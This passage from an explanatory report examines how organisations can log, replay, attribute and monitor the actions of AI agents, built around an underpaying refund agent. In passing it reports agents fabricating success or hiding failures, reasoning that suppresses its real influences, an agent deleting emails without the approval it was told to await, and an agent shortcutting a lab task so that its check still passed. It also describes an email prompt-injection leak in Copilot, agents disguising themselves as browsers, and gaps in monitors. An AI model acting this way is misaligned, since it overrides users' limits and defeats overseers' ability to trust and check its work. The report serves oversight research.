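Companies can also save space by shortening the text, which OpenTelemetry allows, or by keeping only some of the traces. Either can destroy the evidence of a small harm. If the software cuts off long documents, it may remove the paragraph about damaged items. If it keeps only the runs that failed or took unusually long, it will discard the traces of all 10,000 underpayments, because those runs succeeded quickly. A random 1% sample would contain about 100 of them, enough to reveal the pattern, but any particular customer's trace would have a 99% chance of being discarded.

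Privacy is a stronger reason not to log everything. A full trace of the refund could include the customer's name, address and purchases, and anything else the customer mentioned. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, so its conventions make recording them opt-in. A company that records them creates another store of sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse. Wang advises companies to decide before they start recording what to filter, how long to keep the data and who can read it.

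The shop could compromise between full logging and the defaults by deleting the conversations after a few weeks and keeping a short record of each refund for several years. The record would include the order number, the reason for the return, the policy version, the amount owed and the amount paid. That would be enough to find the underpayments, but not to investigate why the agent made them. The order number still links the record to a person, so this reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

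### More records than a clerk would leave

Even with these gaps, an agent leaves a much fuller record than a human clerk does. If a clerk had made the same mistake, the shop would have the payment, the email to the customer and perhaps a short note. Nobody would know whether the clerk had opened the returns policy or relied on memory. An agent's messages, searches and tool calls all pass through software that can record them to the millisecond. Delegating the work to an agent could therefore make it easier to observe.

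This advantage depends on which software keeps the record. Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure, and argue that the platform an agent runs on should keep the record. The shop can trust the $42 in span 8 because it comes from the payment tool, but should give less weight to a closing message in which the agent says it paid the correct amount.

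The comparison with clerks counts against any version of premise 2 that says agents are inherently opaque. It is a weaker reply to the claim that oversight isn't keeping pace, because someone still has to use the records. If an employee spent two minutes reading each trace, reviewing 500,000 refunds a year would take nearly 17,000 hours, the full-time work of about nine people. A program could compare the amount owed with the amount paid in every case, provided the shop had recorded the reason for the return and the version of the policy.

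## Explaining why an agent acted

A record with all of those fields would show that the shop underpaid the customer, but it might not show why. Suppose the shop also kept the full text of each model call, and an investigator finds that the policy search returned an old copy of the returns policy. The old policy said customers "may" get back the delivery charge on a damaged item, while under the current one they always do. The model received the old text along with the customer's message, "I'd like to return this lamp, the base is cracked", and requested a payment of $42.

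The log is consistent with three explanations. The most obvious is that the old document was to blame. The model may instead have misread the request as an ordinary return, in which case the current policy would have made no difference. Or it may have acquired a tendency in training to pay the smaller of two possible amounts, regardless of the policy or what the customer said.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell what caused a failure from what was merely present. A logged search, for example, doesn't prove that the agent used what it found. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules, including the correct one, and then guessed without consulting the list. In *From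 Evidence to Action* (2026), some agents went ahead even when researchers withheld the deciding evidence.

To separate the explanations, the investigator can restart the run just before the payment request, change one thing and see what the agent pays. Each change needs many reruns because the agent may not do the same thing twice. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of typical payments:

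| Change | Misread request | Outdated policy | Trained tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42 | $42 | $42 |
| Complaint states plainly that the lamp arrived damaged | $46 | $42 | $42 |
| Current policy replaces the old copy | $42 | $46 | $42 |
| Different model reads the same text | Either | Either | Probably $46 |

Changing the model is the least informative change, because a different model might differ in how it reads the complaint or the word "may" as well as in its trained tendencies. Repeated underpayment by the same model on many orders where both the complaint and the policy are clear would be better evidence of a trained tendency.

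### A framework for finding possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a more systematic way to list the candidates. It borrows from aviation, where investigators look behind a pilot's error for problems with working conditions, supervision and the organisation. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handles the task, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Applied to the refund, the categories give eleven possible causes:

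| Group | Category | How it could lead to $42 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | Human raters preferred smaller refunds |
| System | Learning methods | Training reinforced the wrong goal |
| System | System prompt (standing instructions) | The instructions stress avoiding overpayment |
| System | Scaffolding (code linking the model to its tools) | The code cuts off the end of the complaint |
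| Contextual | Task definition | The request is ambiguous |
| Contextual | Tools | The refund tool fills in the item price |
| Contextual | Information | The search returns an old policy |
| Cognitive | Observation | The model overlooks "cracked" |
| Cognitive | Understanding | It doesn't treat a crack as damage |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It sees that both rules could apply and picks the cheaper |
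| Cognitive | Action execution | It works out $46 but enters $42 |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The model might misread the complaint because the customer wrote it ambiguously, or because its training included few complaints of this kind. The remedy also depends on the cause, since the shop can replace an old document but only the developer can retrain the model.

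Even developers may struggle to trace a trained tendency to its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

The framework also sets out which records can help test these possibilities. It distinguishes between what belongs in an incident report and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it:

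| Records | Most useful for examining | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three groups | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System documentation and access | System factors | Links to public documentation, exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings | Training details, test results, a log of changes to each version |
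| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's version, functions, instructions, access requirements and use of personal data | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

In the activity logs, the user's prompts and any outside information help investigators examine the context, while scaffolding logs help them examine the system. The model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three groups. Investigators may also need to rerun an incident on the same model version, so under the framework, developers should arrange secure access for them.

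Without such records, an investigation can stall even when the basic facts are known. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

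The framework recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident merits investigation. Agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions may justify longer storage from the start. This advice suits large incidents better than small harms. If the shop kept its refund logs only for the default period, it would delete them before anyone had a reason to save them.

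### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the refund agent wrote "the customer is returning an item, so refund the item price", that would be good evidence that it misread the request, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the model's output.

Researchers commonly test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

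These rates depend partly on who or what judges the reasoning. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a model may also leave the hint out to keep its answer short. Either way, the refund agent's closing message to the customer is worse evidence of its reasons than its chain of thought.

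Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both.

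These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can give a complete argument for an answer it reached another way. The sentence about refunding the item price is clear and leads to $42, but the model could have written it after settling on $42 for another reason. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that observation alone can't distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from a consistent explanation after the fact. Researchers have to alter a written step and see whether the answer changes.

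A mistake in the written reasoning may not have affected the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote down an error and still reached the right answer without writing a correction.

The difficulty of a task probably also affects how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Choosing between $42 and $46 is easy enough that a model may not need to write out its reasoning, so what it writes about a routine refund may deserve less trust than what it writes about a hard mathematics problem.

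Developers also say that written reasoning has become a weaker signal in recent models. OpenAI said this of its latest model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The shop can still easily collect written reasoning from every run and use it to form hypotheses, but it would have to test them in some other way.

### Replay with one thing changed

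Replay is the most direct test of why an agent acted. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five ways to intervene: have the model make the same decision again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the model sees, or switch to another model. The last three match the changes in the lamp test, which were a new policy text, a clearer complaint and a different model.

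Shah also warns against blaming the step that carries out the harmful action, because the agent usually made the decision earlier. Language models are poor at finding that earlier step from the log alone. On one benchmark, the best accuracy was about 14%.

Because agents vary from run to run, a rerun can succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated online retailer, where agents handled tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. One trap was an outdated policy stored beside the current one. Canale and Soulis restored each failed run to a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo:

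effect of a fix = success rate after the fix − success rate after the placebo

Replaying the original action from a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though the agent had failed the first time. Because outcomes can vary even when nothing is changed, the effect of a change should be measured against unchanged reruns. If the refund agent pays $46 in 30% of unchanged reruns and in 90% of reruns with the current policy, the policy accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points.

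Thirteen models tried to repair 62 such failures, with a single action per failure. The best model had an effect of 51.3 points, though its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. In one late-delivery case, nine models changed the same email and raised the success rate by 60 or 80 points. Another model changed a refund amount, and successes fell from three in five to none.

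A fix that works may not reveal where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can repair the run. Similarly, the shop could force a $46 payment in every case like the lamp's without learning why the agent requested $42.

Two causes can also work together. Suppose the agent underpays only when it both reads the old policy and misreads the complaint. Correcting either one would produce $46, so each would appear responsible for the whole error. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added.

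Shah tested the method on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. When the simulation redraws a step, it goes wrong with probability 0.3. Failure is certain if both steps are held at their faulty versions, has probability 0.3 if one is, and has probability 0.09 if neither is. Each step's share is therefore

½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, so the method recovered a known answer. It has not yet been shown to be as accurate on real agents, where nobody knows the causes of an action in advance.

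Replay also depends on restoring the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random-number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving that position too made all 24 match. The mismatches never changed the final score, so it is unclear how often they would mislead an investigator.

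A model that runs on a provider's servers may not reproduce a run exactly, even at its least random setting, so the shop would have to compare rates over many reruns. The shop would also need a simulated payment tool, because otherwise each rerun could send the customer more money.

At roughly two cents a run, rerunning each of the four rows in the lamp test 50 times would cost about $4, as much as the customer lost. Testing all 10,000 underpayments this way would cost about $40,000, the same as the total loss, before paying anyone to do the work. The shop can afford to replay a sample but would struggle to justify replaying every case.

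### Inspection of the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can look for influences that its written reasoning omits. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks information through the model's layers as it writes and compares this with the written reasoning. The results suggest that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how information moves across the whole network, rather than at any single layer.

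Such methods might eventually help identify a trained tendency, which may leave no direct trace in the log. But evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful doesn't show why the agent actually issued a refund. The shop also can't use these methods if it can only access the model through a provider's API.

### What people meant to delegate

Interviews can show what someone wanted the agent to do, which may not be in the log. Tech Policy Press describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. Someone who read only what the model received just before the deletions might conclude that nobody had set a limit. The researcher could correct that mistake, but she couldn't explain how the software had lost her instruction.

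People who supervise an agent may not know how it carried out their request. Data & Society studied this gap between goal, plan and execution through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent initially passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

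Another task required an agent to match leg movements to video frames. The agent used two programming languages, one of which numbers frames from zero and the other from one, so moving data between them can shift every label by a frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Supervisors miss errors like these because the output looks right, and reviewing the steps can take longer than the task seems to warrant. Data & Society cites a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Greater reliability can also make supervision harder, because people become complacent when an agent is usually right.

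The researchers could avoid some mistakes by specifying the method in more detail, but the more they specified, the less they learned about the agent's own ability. Ordinary users also can't be expected to spell out every step.

The shop could make the same kind of mistake. If an order had free delivery, the change-of-mind and damaged-item rules would produce the same refund, so the shop couldn't tell from comparing the amounts owed and paid whether the agent had applied the wrong rule.

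### How much explanation harm measurement needs

Human decisions are often poorly explained as well. A clerk who refunded $42 might say they had misread the email, and the shop would probably accept that without a test. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation of every agent decision. Agents are easier to investigate than clerks in one respect, because the shop can restore an agent to the moment before the payment, with no memory of its first attempt. However, a mistaken explanation of an agent's error may matter more if the same model handles refunds for thousands of customers.

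The shop can count the underpayments without explaining them. It needs more evidence to attribute the loss to delegating the work to an agent, because a clerk given the same outdated policy might also have paid $42. It also needs evidence that the 10,000 underpayments share a cause before it can treat them as one problem. Harms with no single transaction to replay require evidence about whole populations.

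Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behavior. An investigator should either test the case directly, by changing that part of the history and rerunning the agent, or use a method already validated on cases tested this way. Either way, the investigator should report how closely the reruns reproduce the original.

The shop could meet this standard by replaying a random sample of 100 underpayments, for about $400 in model costs. Suppose the error recurs in every unchanged rerun, but replacing the old document with the current policy corrects it in 80 of the 100 cases. The shop could then attribute about 8,000 of the 10,000 underpayments to the old document, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 800. The other 2,000 or so would still count as harm, but the shop would have to record their cause as unknown until another test identified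 it.

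## Who can see what an agent does

The shop can rerun the refund because it keeps the agent's records. The model's developer, the payment company, the customer and a regulator all know less than the shop, and each knows something different. Whether the refund is visible therefore depends on who is looking and which part of it they are trying to see.

The most important parts are the instruction (what the shop and the customer told the agent), the action (the $42 payment) and the harm (the $4 the shop still owes). To see the harm, someone has to know both what the shop paid and what it should have paid.

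| Party | Instruction | Action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, if it also runs the model and its contract lets it read the text | Sees the request to pay and the reported result | Only by checking the request against the complaint and policy |
| Deploying company (the shop) | Yes | Yes | Only by comparing the payment with the policy |
| Tool provider (the payment company) | Only the order to pay $42 | Yes | No |
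| Customer | Their own complaint, but not the shop's instructions | Yes, on a bank statement | Only by checking the statement against the policy |
| Regulator | Only on request | Only on request | Only if somebody complains or it investigates |

The shop comes closest to seeing everything, but it sees only its own records. Suppose the missing $4 leaves the customer's account overdrawn and the bank charges a $30 fee. The customer and the bank know about the fee, but not that an agent applied the wrong rule. The shop could discover the error but would never learn about the fee, so no single party sees the instruction, the action and all of the harm.

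What the model developer sees depends on who runs the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) contrasts OpenAI, which hosts its own models, with Mistral, whose Mistral Large model runs on Microsoft's servers. Mistral's usage data therefore goes to Microsoft. If the shop downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, no outside company would see the instruction.

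Many companies also build their agents on another company's platform, which further limits what each company can see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use Breeze, and those customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link these partial views by joining data on which industries use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm follows. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which connects population-level data on drugs with individual doctors' observations. The parties can link their records only if they can tell which ones concern the same agent.

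### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed three kinds of measure that could make AI agents' activity more visible. They presented the measures as options that needed more research and did not call for companies to adopt them immediately.

An **agent identifier** shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in a request to another company's software. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can read it and whether it identifies a specific agent. It can link to an "agent card", which could list the underlying model's test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask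 the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

If every refund carried an identifier, the payment company could count the refunds that agents issue across all the shops it serves. It still couldn't find the underpayments, because it wouldn't know what each shop owed.

**Real-time monitoring** checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that a deployer or tool provider can step in. Software has to do most of the checking because agents act too fast and too often for people to keep up. This can be done without storing the activity, just as a messaging service can filter out abusive messages without logging every chat. Such monitoring catches only what software can recognise on the spot, so it works best for clear rules such as spending limits. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, a vast number of agents moving money quickly at the same time could cause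 a stock crash, even though each agent's activity may be harmless on its own.

**Activity logs** are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept by the deployer, the tool provider or both. The deployer's log is better for understanding how the agent behaved, while the tool provider's may contain more information about the tool's effects. Chan and colleagues point out that some effects appear only after an agent has stopped running. A user may also start a second agent with the first one's memory and purpose. An investigator would then have to read the two logs together.

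These measures inform the customer only if someone passes the information on. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that people harmed by agents may lack the power to do anything about it, however much they know.

### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents, of which 12 were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, mostly in public documents, as of December 31, 2025. The counts most relevant to visibility were:

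| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Can watermark the media it generates | 3 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Provides detailed traces of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
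| Provides summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| Provides no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only agent that signs its requests. Websites can check each request's digital signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Without a signature, it is much harder to verify which agent made a request or prove what it did.

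Some developers have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant, so it need not follow robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell bots to stay away.

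Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share missing was highest for the business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. A shop that wanted a refund agent would probably use one of those platforms, which generally leave it to the business to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

These counts measure what the public can find out, which may be less than what developers do. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The missing information is still a fair measure of visibility, because a customer or regulator who read the same documents would find the same gaps. The gaps are weaker evidence for premise 2, which is about whether oversight is keeping pace. An earlier edition, covering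 2024, used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two wouldn't reliably show whether disclosure had improved.

### Adoption and standards by late 2026

Logging is the most widely used of the measures Chan and colleagues described, because a company can adopt it without anyone else's agreement. Some products, such as Claude Code, run automated checks. Identifiers are harder to introduce because they are useful only if other companies recognise them.

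Several companies have built identification into payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate bound to the transaction's contents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate an agent, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a standard for how agents check out. These protocols mainly concern agents that buy for customers, whereas the refund agent works for the merchant.

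Elsewhere, companies that sell agent platforms and security products increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, standardise how systems prove who they are and what broad permissions they have, but not their authority over particular operations. So the payment company might be able to confirm that the shop's agent may issue refunds, but not that its limit is $40.

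Authority is even harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from its creation to its retirement. OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to another, works well when a person delegates to one agent, but it doesn't cover a chain in which that agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. Certificates that prove which program is running are more mature, but they can't guarantee what the program will do next.

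Many companies don't yet use the existing tools. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key, the company receiving a request can't tell which of them made it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to close these gaps. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research for agents, as Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes. That month its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked basic questions, such as which details are essential to an agent's identity and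 whether they should stay fixed or change with each task.

NIST received more than 600 responses to the paper, and on October 27 it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet the principles, and it has not yet run its planned demonstrations. The NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI).

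### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

The NIST review by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, examines why information about deployed systems is hard to obtain. The team began with 23 papers and drafted monitoring categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 it held workshops with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the review gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from its collection of papers, which had grown to 87.

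The result was six categories of monitoring. Here they are with an example of each for the refund agent:

| Category | What it measures | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does each payment match the policy? |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Do searches and payments go through? |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and its quality and transparency | Do customers understand how the agent worked out their refund? |
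| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Can a message trick the agent into overpaying? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Do refunds meet consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Are customers of many shops losing money? |

The shop could answer all of these questions except the last, which requires data from other shops.

Rao and colleagues found that such data rarely moves between organisations. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors this and tells it. Deployers may not share because their logs contain personal data that they can't legally pass on without consent, or because they have promised business customers confidentiality. They also gain little by reporting their own failures. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report odd model behaviour that isn't a conventional security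 flaw. If the shop discovered that its model tended to underpay, the developer who could retrain it and other shops that use it might never find out.

The review also finds a gap in how incident logs capture large-scale impacts. It cites a concern that a harm could be spread across thousands of people and be unobservable in any one case. Specialists therefore share a worry close to the one behind premises 4 and 5. But a qualitative review can't show how often such harms occur. Rao and colleagues also excluded society-wide indicators and economic trends, where a diffuse harm might first appear.

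### Agents the organisation doesn't know about

So far, the shop has known that it had an agent, but an organization may not know which AI systems its employees use. Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries. One workshop participant described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where".

Suppose an employee on the returns desk connects a personal agent to the support inbox and lets it issue refunds through the employee's own login. The shop's payment records would show that the employee refunded a customer $42, but not that an agent was involved. The instruction and the rest of the trace would be in the employee's account with an AI company, where the shop couldn't see them, and the AI company wouldn't necessarily know that the work belonged to the shop.

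An agent can also escape notice without borrowing a login. One that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser is hard to pick out from web traffic, and one that runs on an employee's own computer may leave no record with any provider. Even an approved agent can start other agents to help with a task, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for detecting this.

Unknown agents also distort the shop's figures on agent activity. If the shop records all 500,000 refunds by its official agent, it will report that it has a trace for every agent refund. If employees' own agents handle another 50,000, the true share is 91%. The shop could find the missing refunds by starting from its payments instead of its list of agents, and looking for refunds without a trace. Each of these must have come from a clerk or an unknown agent, and the shop could ask the employees concerned which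 it was.

Outside companies could help expose such agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, and that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers to prove they have visibility measures. Neither step would necessarily catch the employee's agent. It uses too little computing power to attract attention, and it could avoid the identifier requirement by clicking through the payment website as a person would.

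### Privacy and the concentration of power

The log of an agent that handles someone's shopping, messages and bank account reveals a great deal about that person. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through deployers, and that governments or deployers could use this for unjustified surveillance. Leaving names out of the log gives only partial protection. In later work cited by Rao and colleagues, Chan and others point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user.

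Wider visibility could also give a few companies more power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel pressure to use those deployers, even if the deployers logged too much or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Asking cloud companies to watch for agents carries a similar risk. Because a handful of them dominate the market, Chan and colleagues equate monitoring their users with monitoring much of society.

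There are ways to limit both risks. Regulators could require identifiers only for high-risk tools, or only from businesses above a certain size. An independent body could certify identifiers for free, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with website security certificates. Access rules could separate summary statistics from individual records and require a compelling reason before anyone saw a name.

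Aggregate analysis goes further by publishing patterns without the records behind them. Anthropic's Clio, for example, produces summaries of how people use its models. Chan and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic so that the result depends very little on any one person. Suppose each customer has at most one refund and the shop publishes the number of underpayments using a standard form of this method, with noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. The standard deviation of the noise is

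√2 / ε

where ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. At ε = 1 the published count would typically be off by one or two. That makes no practical difference to a total of 10,000 underpayments, but it could hide a cluster of three in one small town. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers on the same trade-off between privacy and detail.

Aggregate data is especially useful for monitoring small harms because the pattern matters more than any single case. A regulator could learn that the shop underpaid 10,000 customers by a total of $40,000 without learning who they were, though the shop would still need individual records to pay them back. Aggregation also works only if someone has recorded what each customer should have received, which a summary of conversations might not include.

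The objection about power is harder to answer this way, because somebody still holds the raw records and decides what to count. When an AI company analyses its own traffic, the public learns only what the company chooses to publish. Governments could choose the statistics instead. Stein and colleagues note that the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. A consumer regulator could ask every shop for its number of damaged-item refunds and the total amount it underpaid on them, then add up the figures. The regulator would not need customers' names, but it would have to trust each shop's calculations or send an auditor to check them against the records.

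## Monitoring coverage and time to detection

An auditor who checks the shop's figures also needs to know how much of its agents' activity they cover. Nobody can test premise 2, that oversight is lagging behind delegation, without the same information. **Monitoring coverage** is the share of agent activity that an organisation both records and checks. An action can escape at three points. The organisation may not know about the agent that took it, its software may not have kept a record, or nobody may have examined the record. Coverage is therefore a product:

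coverage = share by known agents × share of those recorded × share of those checked

A check can also examine a harmful action and pass it. **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful actions a check flags among the harmful actions it examines, so

share of harm flagged = coverage × sensitivity

### A million actions

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a quarter and one in 2,000 is harmful, which makes 500. Known agents take 80% of the actions, the company records 70% of those, and its checks examine 50% of the records. Coverage is 28%. If the checks have a sensitivity of 60% and harm is spread evenly, the 500 harmful actions end up as follows:

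| Outcome | Calculation | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown agent took the action | 500 × 20% | 100 |
| A known agent took it and left no record | 400 × 30% | 120 |
| Nobody checked the record | 280 × 50% | 140 |
| A check examined it and passed it | 140 × 40% | 56 |
| A check flagged it | 140 × 60% | 84 |

Each share is at least half, yet the company flags only 84 of the 500, or 17%.

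The checks can also flag harmless actions by mistake. If they flag 0.5% of the 279,860 harmless actions they examine, they produce about 1,400 false alerts, and only about one alert in 18 is real. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take nearly 250 hours, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 17 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real. The 84 is therefore an upper limit on the harm the company detects.

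Checking every record would double the number of harmful actions flagged to 168, but would also double false alerts to about 2,800. Raising sensitivity to 90% instead would flag 126 harmful actions without adding false alerts, provided the false alarm rate stayed the same.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm is spread evenly. If unknown agents took 300 of the 500 harmful actions, the same checks would flag only 42.

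Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to find, because a list of alerts doesn't show what the checks missed. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting error rates for a check that runs on live agents at Uber. On the team's own test set, the check detected 93.5% of requests that fell outside an agent's job, while a generic check based on a language model detected 57.3%. For live traffic, the paper reports only that error rates are very low.

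Their check covers the customer's message and the agent's final response, but not the actions in between. It would probably pass the lamp refund, since the complaint was proper and the closing message was polite. A check can catch nearly every off-topic request but no underpayments, so anyone reporting a check's sensitivity needs to state which kind of harm the figure applies to.

### Coverage by agent, by action and by risk

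The denominator can change the answer even when everyone agrees on what was checked. Suppose the online shop has five agents and checks all the work of four of them:

| Agent | Checked | Actions a year | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | No | 500,000 | $20 million |
| Delivery updates | Yes | 400,000 | None |
| Product descriptions | Yes | 50,000 | None |
| Staff rotas | Yes | 30,000 | None |
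| Stock orders | Yes | 20,000 | $5 million |
| **Coverage** | **80% of agents** | **50% of actions** | **20% of money** |

The shop could truthfully publish any of the three percentages. The 80% is the least useful, because it gives the agent that writes staff rotas the same weight as the one that pays customers.

Money is only a rough measure of risk. A delivery update sent to the wrong person could reveal someone's address, and a bad rota could cost an employee a week's wages. Weighting by risk also means the shop will look last at the actions whose errors cost four dollars. To avoid neglecting these small harms, it could also check a small random sample of all actions.

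### What the surveys measured

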